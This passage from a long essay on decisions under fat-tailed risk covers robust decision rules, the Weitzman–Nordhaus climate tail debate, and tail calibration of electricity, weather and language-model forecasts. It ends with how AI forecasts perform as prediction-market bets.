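max over actions a of [min over distributions P in the set of E_P u(a)].

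The rule explains a well-known choice that expected utility can't. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the urn with known proportions, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the other urn accounts for this, because red and black would each need a chance below 50%. The preference makes sense if people judge each bet by the worst proportions they think possible.

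Without cover, the firm's worst-case average cost is £72,500, so it should buy cover at either £30,000 or £60,000. If the firm narrows the set because it thinks q lies between 10% and 40%, the worst-case average cost falls to £38,000, so it should buy at £30,000 but not at £60,000.

The result therefore depends on who chooses the models in the set. Adding an α of 1.1 raises the worst case to £110,000, and adding 1.05 raises it to £210,000. A firm that estimated α from only 25 past losses, and included every value in the resulting interval of 0.7 to 1.6, would buy at any price.

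*Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt and colleagues, 2026) proves that enlarging the set of conditions considered can never improve a decision's worst-case value. In one example, a doctor chooses a treatment when the patient's cholesterol reading may be off by up to ε. If the doctor sets ε too low, the choice looks safer than it is. In a simulation with three possible decisions, the paper's method had better average and worst-case results than five alternatives, but the errors in the test stayed within the ε used by the method.

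### Regret and the menu

Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951. The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best action would have been in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | α = 3 | α = 1.16 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret if the firm buys at £30,000 | £15,000 | £0 | £15,000 |
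| Regret if it does not buy | £0 | £42,500 | £42,500 |
| Regret if the firm buys at £60,000 | £45,000 | £0 | £45,000 |
| Regret if it does not buy | £0 | £12,500 | £12,500 |

The firm should therefore buy at £30,000 and decline at £60,000. Its choice switches from buying to declining at £43,750, halfway between the two expected losses. With two actions and two tails, minimizing the largest regret leads to the same choice as assuming that each tail has a 50% chance. The worst-case rule leads to the same choice as assuming that the fatter tail is certain, so a firm that uses either rule is implicitly relying on a probability even though it never states one.

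Here is how the rules compare.

| Rule | Cover at £30,000 | Cover at £60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Buy if q is above 26% | Buy if q is above 78% |
| Shortfall limit of £2 million | Buy if q is above 9% | Buy if q is above 9% |
| Worst case over both tails | Buy | Buy |
| Minimax regret | Buy | Do not buy |

A drawback of minimax regret is that an adviser can change which of two options it recommends by adding a third that the firm would reject. Suppose that ordinary cover costs £60,000 and the insurer also offers a contract that pays twice the loss for £90,000. Counting the payouts, this double cover costs the firm an average of £75,000 if α is 3 and £17,500 if α is 1.16. The largest regrets are now £55,000 for no cover, £45,000 for ordinary cover and £60,000 for double cover. Under this rule, the firm should buy ordinary cover, although it would have declined it if double cover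 had not been on offer. Under the other rules in the table, adding an option never changes the order of the existing ones.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Expected utility has its own difficulty with fat tails, because extremely unlikely outcomes can dominate the calculation. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) gave the best-known version, later called the dismal theorem. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and suppose an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ), where γ measures aversion to risk. The amount people would give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future is then proportional to the average of C^(−γ).

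If ln C follows a normal distribution with known mean μ and standard deviation s, this average is exp(−γμ + γ²s²/2), which is finite. But if people have to estimate s from n past observations, with no firm prior view of its size, their uncertainty about ln C follows a Student-t distribution, which has power-law tails. As ln C falls, its probability density shrinks only as a power of |ln C|, while C^(−γ) grows exponentially. The average is therefore infinite, however large n is, and people should be willing to give up everything they have for a little security.

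To show that this could matter for the climate, Weitzman combined the upper tails of 22 studies and allowed for extra gases that warming soils might release. He estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain". To get a finite answer, he put a limit on how bad the end of civilization could be, similar to the value economists place on preventing a death, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit.

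William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics at Yale, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and he expanded the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). A utility function that treats near-zero consumption as infinitely bad implies that we should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might hit the Earth, however tiny the chance. He thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

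Nordhaus also estimated how fat the tail of economic disasters has been, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of at least 15%, the tail index was about 4.2. By his estimate, the theorem holds only if risk aversion, γ, is greater than one plus the tail index, or about 5.2 here, which is higher than people normally show.

Nordhaus's evidence is weaker than it looks. If the chance that consumption C falls below a level c shrinks like c^α, its density shrinks like c^(α−1), so the average of C^(−γ) is infinite whenever γ is at least α. Adding one to the tail index gives the right cut-off for expected utility, but not for the quantity Weitzman used. For falls of more than 70%, Nordhaus estimated a tail index of 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75. His climate model uses a γ of 2, only half a standard error below that estimate.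 The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, and a single country in collapse can still get aid from the rest of the world.

Weitzman had already answered the earlier paper in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), writing that he cared more about the basic idea than the mathematics he had used to express it. He pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit studies are fragile too. Their estimates of the harm from extreme warming are guesses, made by extending a formula that fits mild warming, and a small change to the formula can justify much deeper cuts in emissions. Nordhaus later argued from ice cores that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming, but that temperature limit doesn't usefully limit the harm.

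Both men ended up putting a limit on how bad the worst outcome could be, so they disagreed mainly about how much the extreme tail still matters. Nordhaus suggests testing this by adding rarer events to the analysis. Suppose planners would keep buildings 100 metres from a fault if they ignored earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years. They can repeat the analysis with earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000, and see whether the distance stops changing much. Nordhaus also notes that the dismal theorem does not include policies, which matters because a tail risk should affect a decision only if some action can change it. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect what anyone should do.

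The firm can run the same check. If α is 1.16, cover at £30,000 is worth its price once the firm counts losses of up to about £28 million. Cover at £60,000 is worth it only if the firm counts losses of up to £59 billion, which few firms could suffer and few insurers could pay. Limits on the owners' losses matter even more. If the owners can lose no more than £5 million, the large losses cost them an average of £24,200 a year with the fatter tail. The £30,000 contract then costs them more than it saves on average, whichever tail is true, so declining it is also the better choice under the worst-case and minimax-regret rules. An adviser should therefore find out how much the user can lose before debating which rule to apply.

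### Precaution for systemic ruin

Taleb and colleagues limit the precautionary principle to systemic ruin, as Taleb later did in the pandemic debate. They apply it only when a risk has a fat tail and the harm could spread through the whole system. In those cases, those who propose an action must show with near-certainty that it is safe. For other risks they accept ordinary risk management, and they leave individuals to decide whether to risk everything they own. The firm's insurance decision falls outside the principle even if its tail is fat, because the harm would not spread through the whole system.

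One rule treats the cost of ruin as infinite because ruin is permanent, so no finite gain can make up for any chance of it. Its proponents add that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

Two of their examples show how much depends on the classification. They allow cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because scientists have studied the dangers closely and the harm from an accident would be local. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, because the plants can crossbreed with wild ones and nobody could undo the change. They note that in 2014 almost 90% of American corn and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified. But a crop can spread widely without doing any harm, and they argue that total ruin is possible but don't show how it would happen.

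The argument from infinity also fails if both choices carry some risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues themselves warn about relying on a single crop and cite the potato famine of the nineteenth century. If a modified crop could survive a disease that would otherwise cause a global famine, banning it might also lead to ruin. Both choices would then have infinite expected harm, and the principle would give no reason to prefer either one.

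### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a procedure called robust decision making at RAND, an American research organization. Analysts propose several plans and simulate each one in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions that make a plan fail, revise the plan to deal with them, and simulate it again. They then show decision-makers what each plan costs and which conditions still make it fail, and leave the choice to them.

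In the insurance example, this procedure would shift the argument from probabilities to the value of α. Going without cover costs more on average than a £30,000 premium if α is below 1.5, and more than a £60,000 premium if α is below 1.2. An interval from 0.7 to 1.6 lies almost entirely below 1.5, so the firm has a good case for paying £30,000. But the interval extends well to either side of 1.2, so the firm still can't tell whether to pay £60,000.

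RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes a real application at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. The agency planned to use 75% more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled water by 2025, but it had not checked how the plan would perform in a changing climate. Projections from 21 climate models suggested that winter rain and snow might rise by about 10% but would more likely fall, by up to 20%.

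The researchers simulated the plan in 200 futures with declining rain and snow, and varied other factors such as the cost of imported water. They counted the plan as failing if supplying water and making up shortages cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20% above the expected cost. It failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. Failure was likely only when three things happened together: rain and snow declined sharply, climate change cut imports heavily, and less water seeped into the local groundwater basin.

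They then compared nine plans. If the agency kept its current plan but agreed to save more water and capture more storm water whenever its reserves ran low, the number of failures fell from about 120 to 30. Taking every extra measure from the start removed almost all of them. One of those measures, a larger store of water for dry years, helped in temporary droughts but not when the climate kept getting drier.

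These counts are not probabilities, because the researchers left out the wetter futures and nobody claimed that the remaining 200 were equally likely. The results also depend on the 3.75-billion-dollar limit and on the plans the agency thought of. The agency's choice was also easy, because it expected local water to become cheaper than imports, so acting early saved money as well as reducing risk. The main drawbacks were staff time and political effort. A firm that pays £60,000 a year for cover it may never use faces a harder choice, which it could not settle with simulations alone.

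According to RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, the district has used methods for deep uncertainty since its 2010 plan, and RAND completed a study of its 2015 plan in early 2020.

### Adding language models

Building a simulation takes time and expertise, and language models can do some of the work. Pei and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, an older OpenAI model, to turn a written description of a problem into a simulation. The model listed the choices, goals and uncertainties, added the viewpoints of other people involved, combined all of these and wrote the code. The researchers checked each step. One test problem was about a town that must limit pollution in its lake, and the other was about a wind-power producer that sells electricity in a daily market.

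The model needed an average of about one correction at the first step with a full description, but between four and five with a brief description of the electricity market. In one such case, it left out the penalty for delivering too little power, which the brief description did not mention. Without this part of the producer's payoff function, a risky bid looks safer than it is. In a lake simulation, the code used the wrong distribution for natural pollution and failed to find the level at which the damage becomes irreversible. The researchers caught these errors because they already had a correct version to compare with, which a user with a new problem would not have.

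The researchers also counted some useful caution as a mistake. The model's output included the possibility that supposedly fixed features of the electricity market might shift over the long term. The researchers had the model remove this idea because it did not match their reference version, though a real planner might have wanted to keep it.

*YUKTI* (Mishra, 2026) uses the language model only to describe the problem and leaves the calculations to other software. Each relationship in the description becomes a formula with a range of possible values instead of a single number, and a label shows whether the values came from the user, published data or the system's own assumptions. The software finds a pool of good options and then redraws the uncertain values many times, sometimes changing the formulas too. Each option's score, ρ, is the share of draws in which it stays within the limits and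 no other option beats it on every goal.

Mishra also proves a result about regret, using a stricter version of ρ that counts only the draws in which an option is the best in the pool:

average regret = (1 − ρ) × average regret when the option is not the best.

A high score can mislead when tails are fat because it reflects how often an option loses but not by how much. Suppose q is 30% and cover costs £30,000. Going without cover is the better choice in 70% of draws, so it has the higher score. But its average regret is £12,750 (30% of £42,500), compared with £10,500 (70% of £15,000) for buying cover. For this reason, in the two main tests, the system chose the option with the best results in the worst quarter of cases. The theorem also measures regret only against the options in the pool, so this regret can be low even if the software has missed a much better option.

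One test compared plans for getting more people screened for cancer. The effect of each measure on its own came from published trials, and Mishra invented a world in which the measures worked less well together. A plan based on adding up the separate effects used every measure and had an average regret of 1.09, while the robust plan used one measure and had a regret of 0.02. However, the system had been told to consider that combined measures might have diminishing returns, which the simpler plan wrongly ignored. The test therefore shows that the method works when someone has guessed the right kind of error.

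The other test used records of 41,188 marketing calls by a Portuguese bank. For each group of customers, the system chose whether to call a mobile or a landline and how often. Mishra estimated the success rates from 60% of the records and checked the choices on the rest, repeating this with 12 random splits.

| Rule | Share of customers who signed up |
|---|---|
| What the bank actually did | 11.4% |
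| Highest estimated success rate | 14.6% |
| Best result in the worst quarter of cases | 15.2% |
| Best choice in hindsight | 17.4% |

Most of the gain came from using the data at all, and allowing for uncertainty added 0.6 percentage points. When Mishra instead trained the system on earlier calls and tested it on later ones, the robust rule did worse than the bank (21.4% against 24.7%) because customers' behaviour had changed. Each call also had only two possible results, so the test can't show how the method would perform when a few huge losses make up most of the total.

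## Forecasts checked against extreme outcomes

The firm choosing between insurance contracts had too few large losses to tell how fat the tail of its loss distribution was. But electricity prices and temperatures are recorded thousands of times a year, so researchers can check whether forecasts of them remain accurate in the few cases that turn out extreme.

### A year of British electricity prices

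A daily auction on the exchange EPEX SPOT sets a price for each hour of the next day's electricity in Great Britain. The median price in 2025 was about £81 per megawatt-hour, but the highest was £620, up from £430 in 2024 and £260 in 2023. Prices passed £200 in 52 of the 8,759 hours in 2025. A supplier that has promised its customers a fixed price can lose a lot of money in those hours.

In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) designed several models on data from 2023 and 2024, then forecast the electricity price for every hour of 2025. They refitted the models each week and used only information available by 09:20 on the day before, when bidding closes. The inputs included recent prices, the cost of gas, and forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. For each hour, each model produced eleven percentiles of the price, from the 5th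 to the 95th. The 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90% interval, whose coverage is the share of actual prices that fell inside it.

One model was a neural network that learns a smooth relationship between conditions and prices. Another was a quantile forest, whose 500 decision trees match the coming hour to past hours with similar conditions and use the prices in those hours to make the forecast. The third, LEAR, was a standard linear benchmark.

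| Model | CRPS (lower is better) | Coverage, all hours | Average width of interval | Coverage above £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAR benchmark | 6.52 | 89.3% | £37.40 | 6% (3 of 52 hours) |
| Neural network | 5.59 | 89.5% | £32.50 | 12% (6 hours) |
| Quantile forest | 5.85 | 91.7% | £36.60 | 71% (37 hours) |
| Network, recalibrated | – | 90.0% | £34.10 | 19% (10 hours) |
| All three models combined | 5.14 | 90.0% | £32.80 | 65% (34 hours) |

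The network's CRPS, which scores the whole distribution, was 4% better than the forest's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anyone choosing by that score, or by how close overall coverage came to 90%, would have picked the network. Covering all 52 extreme hours would have raised the network's overall coverage only from 89.5% to 90.0%.

The gap probably comes from how each model builds its upper tail. The forest reuses prices from the past year, so old spikes stay in its forecasts. The network was trained on few spikes, and its smooth curve falls back towards ordinary prices. But the forest can't forecast a price above the highest in its records, which was £430 at the start of 2025. When Agrawal and O'Sullivan removed the wind forecasts, the forest's errors rose by 38%. When they removed gas prices, the network's errors rose by 20% and the forest's by only 2%. They suggest that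 the forest picks out hours when supply will be tight, while the network's forecasts depend on the cost of fuel.

Low coverage of prices above £200 doesn't prove that a forecast was miscalibrated. Even with a calibrated 90% interval, 5% of prices, or about 438 hours a year, should be above the upper limit, and all 52 extreme hours could be among them. A forecaster who gave the same calibrated distribution for every hour of 2025 would have covered none of the 52. Picking hours by the price that occurred is also subject to the forecaster's dilemma, even though Agrawal and O'Sullivan fixed the £200 level in advance.

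A score that uses every hour gives better evidence for the forest. The loss for the 95th percentile, which is a proper score, penalises a price above the forecast 19 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. The forest's average loss was 1.22 and the network's was 1.39. That difference has not been tested for significance, and the 52 hours hold less information than 52 separate events would, because high prices come in runs. One week in January had 13 of the year's 123 hours above £150.

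### Recalibrating and combining

Conformal recalibration uses a forecaster's recent errors to widen prediction intervals that miss too often. Agrawal and O'Sullivan applied it to the network in three steps.

1. For each hour in the latest 60 days of available prices, record how far the price ended above the top of the interval, counting it as negative if the price was below.
2. Take roughly the 95th percentile of these 1,440 figures.
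3. Add that amount to the top of every interval for the next day, and treat the bottom in the same way.

If the coming day resembles the past 60 days, about 5% of prices will then land above the 90% interval and about 5% below it. This worked as intended for the average hour, raising coverage of the 90% intervals from 89.5% to 90.0% and coverage of the 80% intervals from 77.8% to 80.1%.

The correction did little for the spikes because it was the same for every hour. The average interval grew by only £1.60, too little to cover a price £100 above the top. Raising every interval by £100 would catch more spikes, but it would make the forecast useless for the other 99% of hours. A fixed correction based on late 2024 brought no additional hours above £200 inside the interval.

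Weather forecasts can have accurate intervals on average and still miss too often on extreme days. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, used a version of conformal prediction that adjusts the forecast's intervals after each outcome. With a step size of 1°C, a miss widens a 90% interval by 0.9°C at each end and a hit narrows it by 0.1°C, so the width settles when one outcome in ten is a miss. In the long run, the intervals are guaranteed to contain the target share of outcomes for any bounded quantity, however poor the original forecast. In tests on three AI weather models, average coverage came within a tenth of a percentage point of its target after about a month. The guarantee does not apply to extreme days taken alone. On those days, coverage improved but stayed too low for temperature,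 and barely improved for rain and snow.

Asch and colleagues conclude that the original models misstate the likelihood of extremes. Their coverage figures can't establish this, because the figures also come from days selected by outcome.

Combining models worked much better on the electricity spikes. For each percentile, Agrawal and O'Sullivan regressed past prices on the three models' earlier forecasts of that percentile, and used the result to weight the new forecasts. The forest got more weight than the network in both tails and less in the middle. The combined intervals covered 65% of the hours above £200 and were only 30p wider on average than the network's, so they were wide mainly in the hours when wide intervals were needed. Adding LEAR to the other two models improved the centre of the forecast but not the coverage of spikes.

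For 10 MWh traded in a given hour, the combination's median forecast was on average £6.30 closer to the true cost than the network's. The same 10 MWh cost about £810 at the median price and £6,200 at the year's peak. None of the models describes prices beyond the 95th percentile, so a buyer can't use them to calculate the average cost of a spike or a fair price for cover against one.

### Ranges from language models

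The electricity models learned from thousands of past prices, but a language model asked how large next year's silver shortage will be has no such record behind the range it gives. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions of this kind, drawn from news articles and resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search an archive of about 320,000 articles before giving a 90% interval.

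No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, GPT-5.4 had 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. The true answers fell outside the intervals two to four times as often as they should have. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than older ones from the same companies, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

When the prompt did not mention a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2%, which suggests that a user who asks only for "a range" will get one that is too narrow. Extra reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did not help GPT-5.1.

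Coverage also fell as the answers got larger. It was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but when the answer was over 100,000, it was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several. This is weaker evidence about tails than it seems, because a large number need not be extreme. A city's population next year may be in the millions and still be easy to forecast. Grouping questions by their answers also selects on the outcome, so even well-calibrated intervals will tend to look too low in the group with the largest answers.

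Comparing confidence levels avoids this problem. Qin and Andriushchenko asked three of the models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals on the same questions. The intervals widened as the confidence level rose, but not by enough. The shortfall was largest at 95%, so the models were least reliable about the outcomes to which they gave the lowest probability.

Coverage treats a near miss and a tenfold miss alike. The benchmark also has a score that measures how far the true answer falls outside the interval, but it uses a logarithmic scale so that questions with large answers don't dominate the average. On that scale, a forecast gets the same penalty for a true answer ten times the top of its interval, whether the top was £1,000 or £1 million. Someone who has to pay the difference would owe £9,000 in the first case and £9 million in the second.

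### Weather the models had never seen

AI weather models learn from past weather data, usually the global reconstruction ERA5, so they might fail on any event stronger than those in their training data. Physics-based models instead solve equations for the movement of the atmosphere, which apply to record-breaking storms as much as to mild ones.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of a model called FourCastNet on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The researchers trained the versions on data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and another on data without any tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest classes.

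All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so a general score did not reveal that the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms. A version whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin could still forecast them there, apparently by learning from storms elsewhere.

This distinction helps to explain how two AI models forecast extreme rain in Dubai in April 2024. An average of 60 mm fell in 12 hours over an area 100 km square around the city. The previous maximum there in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS forecast a peak of more than 50 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that the training data included many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain, and found no evidence that the two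 models had extrapolated from weaker storms. A third model, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm.

Other kinds of model may be able to go beyond their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall generator that produced storms as extreme as those its developers had withheld from training. Such a generator could help an insurer estimate a tail, but it does not forecast when a storm will come.

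### Two verdicts on record heat

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested forecasts of weather that broke local records. For heat, they found 162,751 cases in 2020 where the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 high for that place and calendar month. They compared three AI models with HRES, the most detailed single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Two of the three beat HRES on temperature overall, but HRES did better than all of them on heat, cold and wind records. The AI models underestimated record heat, and the error grew the further the temperature rose above the previous record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

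In October 2026, Wessel and colleagues tested a different kind of forecast and reached the opposite conclusion about heat. The models in the April study each gave a single number. Developers usually train such models to minimise squared error, so the models learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 70% chance of 36°C tomorrow and a 30% chance of 42°C, the average is 37.8°C. A model that forecasts 37.8°C has the average exactly right, but its forecast will be 4.2°C too low whenever the local record of 40°C is broken.

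Averaging explains why the errors grew with the size of the record, but it can't fully explain why HRES did better. On the record-breaking days, a simulation that picked one of the two temperatures at random would have a larger typical (root-mean-square) error than the average, 5.0°C compared with 4.2°C.

The choice of reference data also seems to be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues mainly checked the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a coarser grid with the same reference for every model. For temperature records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when checked against ECMWF's analysis. HRES still forecast the strength of record winds better with either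 reference.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts over the world's land in 2022. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, here 50 or more, that together give a probability for each outcome. The comparison included ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a version of that ensemble with a standard statistical correction, and two AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2.

| | Physics | Physics, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
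|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Share of records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Actual records for each one expected from the forecasts | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.97 |

The Brier scores include every day, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma. The AI systems' probabilities for records were also close to the observed frequencies. The simple correction lowered the physics ensemble's share of missed records to the AI systems' level, but the corrected ensemble forecast too many records.

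The AI forecasts were less impressive at individual weather stations. They still beat the physics ensemble against measurements from 5,778 stations, but 50–52% of station records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% that were hotter than every physics forecast. The results also depended on the reference data. ERA5 had about 623,000 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's analysis had about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. Against ERA5, the AI systems lost much of their advantage, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some times of day.

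Van Velthoven and colleagues evaluated forecasts of temperatures well beyond the old record. For forecasts two days ahead, four AI ensembles improved on the physics ensemble's tail-weighted CRPS by 18–34% at the record itself and by 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. The standard deviation here measures how much the month's maximum varies from year to year.

Most of that second gain came from fewer false alarms. The physics ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. There were only 28 actual cases, counting each place and time separately, and on those WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. Fewer false alarms can save a user money, but they don't show that a system will forecast the worst heat when it is coming. The evidence for extreme cold was stronger, because all four AI systems also did better than the physics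 ensemble on the cases that occurred.

Success with record heat may not carry over to fat-tailed quantities. Temperatures pass old records by a few degrees, whereas the highest electricity price in 2025 was more than seven times the median. Wessel and colleagues say it is still unclear whether AI models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record. Forecasts of cyclones within that record have improved. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) reports that the model WeatherNext Cyclones forecast storms from 2023 to 2025 about as accurately as leading operational models, but a day or more earlier. The model can also produce ensembles of 1,000 forecasts. An ordinary ensemble of 50 gives probabilities only in steps of 2%, which is too coarse for a government that should act on a 0.2% chance.

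### Better forecasts and better protection

These tests can show whether a forecaster's tails match what happened, but they don't measure what users did with the forecasts. The best model for a user can depend on how much harm false alarms and misses would cause them. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that single-number AI forecasts generally score better than HRES when false alarms count for more than misses, but HRES usually scores better when only the extremes that occurred count. A hospital preparing for a heatwave and a factory deciding whether to shut could therefore sensibly choose different models.

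Agrawal and O'Sullivan did not model any purchases or contracts, so their study can't show whether the forest or the combination would have saved a supplier money. To find out, researchers would have to record how much cover a supplier bought after seeing each forecast, what it paid and what it lost. A supplier that had already bought all its power at a fixed price would have paid the same whichever model it used.

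More than one kind of model forecast the Dubai storm accurately, including ECMWF's physics-based system. The flooding still killed five people and caused insured losses of about $3 billion. Nobody can tell how much of that damage a better forecast would have prevented without knowing who received a warning and what they could have done about it.

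## AI forecasts turned into bets

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Because the prices and outcomes are recorded, researchers can calculate what a user would have won or lost by betting on an AI system's forecasts. Many of the contracts are about sports and elections, the subjects Taleb and his colleagues wanted forecasters tested on.

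### How accurate AI forecasters are now

The best AI systems now forecast such events about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives the same questions to bots and to ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. The professionals still took the top four individual places and beat a team of all 274 bots by 12 points per question. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, notes that bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in August, including first.

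Results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was. Progress has still been fast. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found OpenAI's o3 well behind a group of experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for November 2026.

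Market prices are harder to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries, old and new, with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is demanding because ForecastBench gives forecasters a price that is ten days older.

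Even the older price raises scores a great deal. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering "50%" scores 50. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. A model can look accurate by staying close to the market, but nobody can make money by betting on a forecast that copies the price.

Models given only the question forecast little better than the overall frequency of "yes". In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), four Claude models, the newest of them Sonnet 4.6, had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 with no news or prices. Lower scores are better, and giving that frequency every time would have scored about 0.216. The strongest forecasters are mostly specialised systems that search for news and combine several forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT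 and Claude about six months behind them. It also lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, as an open problem. Advice often depends on such questions because users want to know what will happen if they act.

### Good scores and losing bets

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark they called Prophet Arena to test 23 models on 1,367 Kalshi events, 76% of them about sports. Every model received the same news and prices. The researchers then simulated a bettor who put $1 on every contract, choosing whichever of Yes or No had the higher expected return under the model's forecast. These are the results for five of the models, all since replaced by newer ones.

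| | Brier score | Calibration error | Money back per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 94.3¢ |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 86.4¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 90.9¢ |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 88.3¢ |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 80.5¢ |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | 89.9¢ |

Grok 4 came second by Brier score but fourth by return, while Claude Sonnet 4 had the best calibration but only the third-best Brier score. None of the models broke even, so a good score did not guarantee a profit. The exact order by return means little, because the margins of error on the returns run from 4 to 10 cents.

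Part of the reason is the betting rule, which stakes the same $1 however small the gap between the model's forecast and the market price. Suppose a contract costs 2 cents, the model's forecast is 3%, and the true chance is 1%. The bettor buys 50 contracts and gets back 50 cents on average, so an error of two percentage points loses half the stake. With a price of 50 cents, a forecast of 51% and a true chance of 49%, an error of the same size loses 2% of the stake, though the Brier score penalizes both errors equally.

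### Profit as accuracy plus disagreement

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, looked for a way to size bets so that a forecaster who is more accurate than the market will also make money. They cite earlier work by Jang and colleagues and by Della Vedova on forecasters who predicted better than the market but did not profit. When accuracy is measured by the Brier score, they propose buying contracts in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price.

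Let q be the price of a contract, p the forecast and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor buys 2(p − q) contracts, or sells them if this number is negative. Each contract costs q and pays y, so the profit is 2(p − q)(y − q). The market's Brier penalty minus the forecaster's is

(q − y)² − (p − y)² = (p − q)(2y − p − q).

Adding (p − q)² to the right-hand side gives 2(p − q)(y − q), which is the profit. So, before trading costs,

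profit = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)².

The term in square brackets is the forecaster's score advantage, and the last term is the divergence from the market. Trading costs are subtracted from the total. They include fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the worse price a bettor gets on a large order. The identity holds for each outcome, so it also holds for the average over any series of bets.

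The divergence is never negative, so a forecaster can make money while being less accurate than the market. In one of the paper's examples, the price is 50 cents, the forecast is 90% and the true chance is 60%. The forecast is off by 30 points and the market by 10. The score advantage averages −0.08 and the divergence is 0.16, which add up to an average gain of 8 cents on a 40-cent stake.

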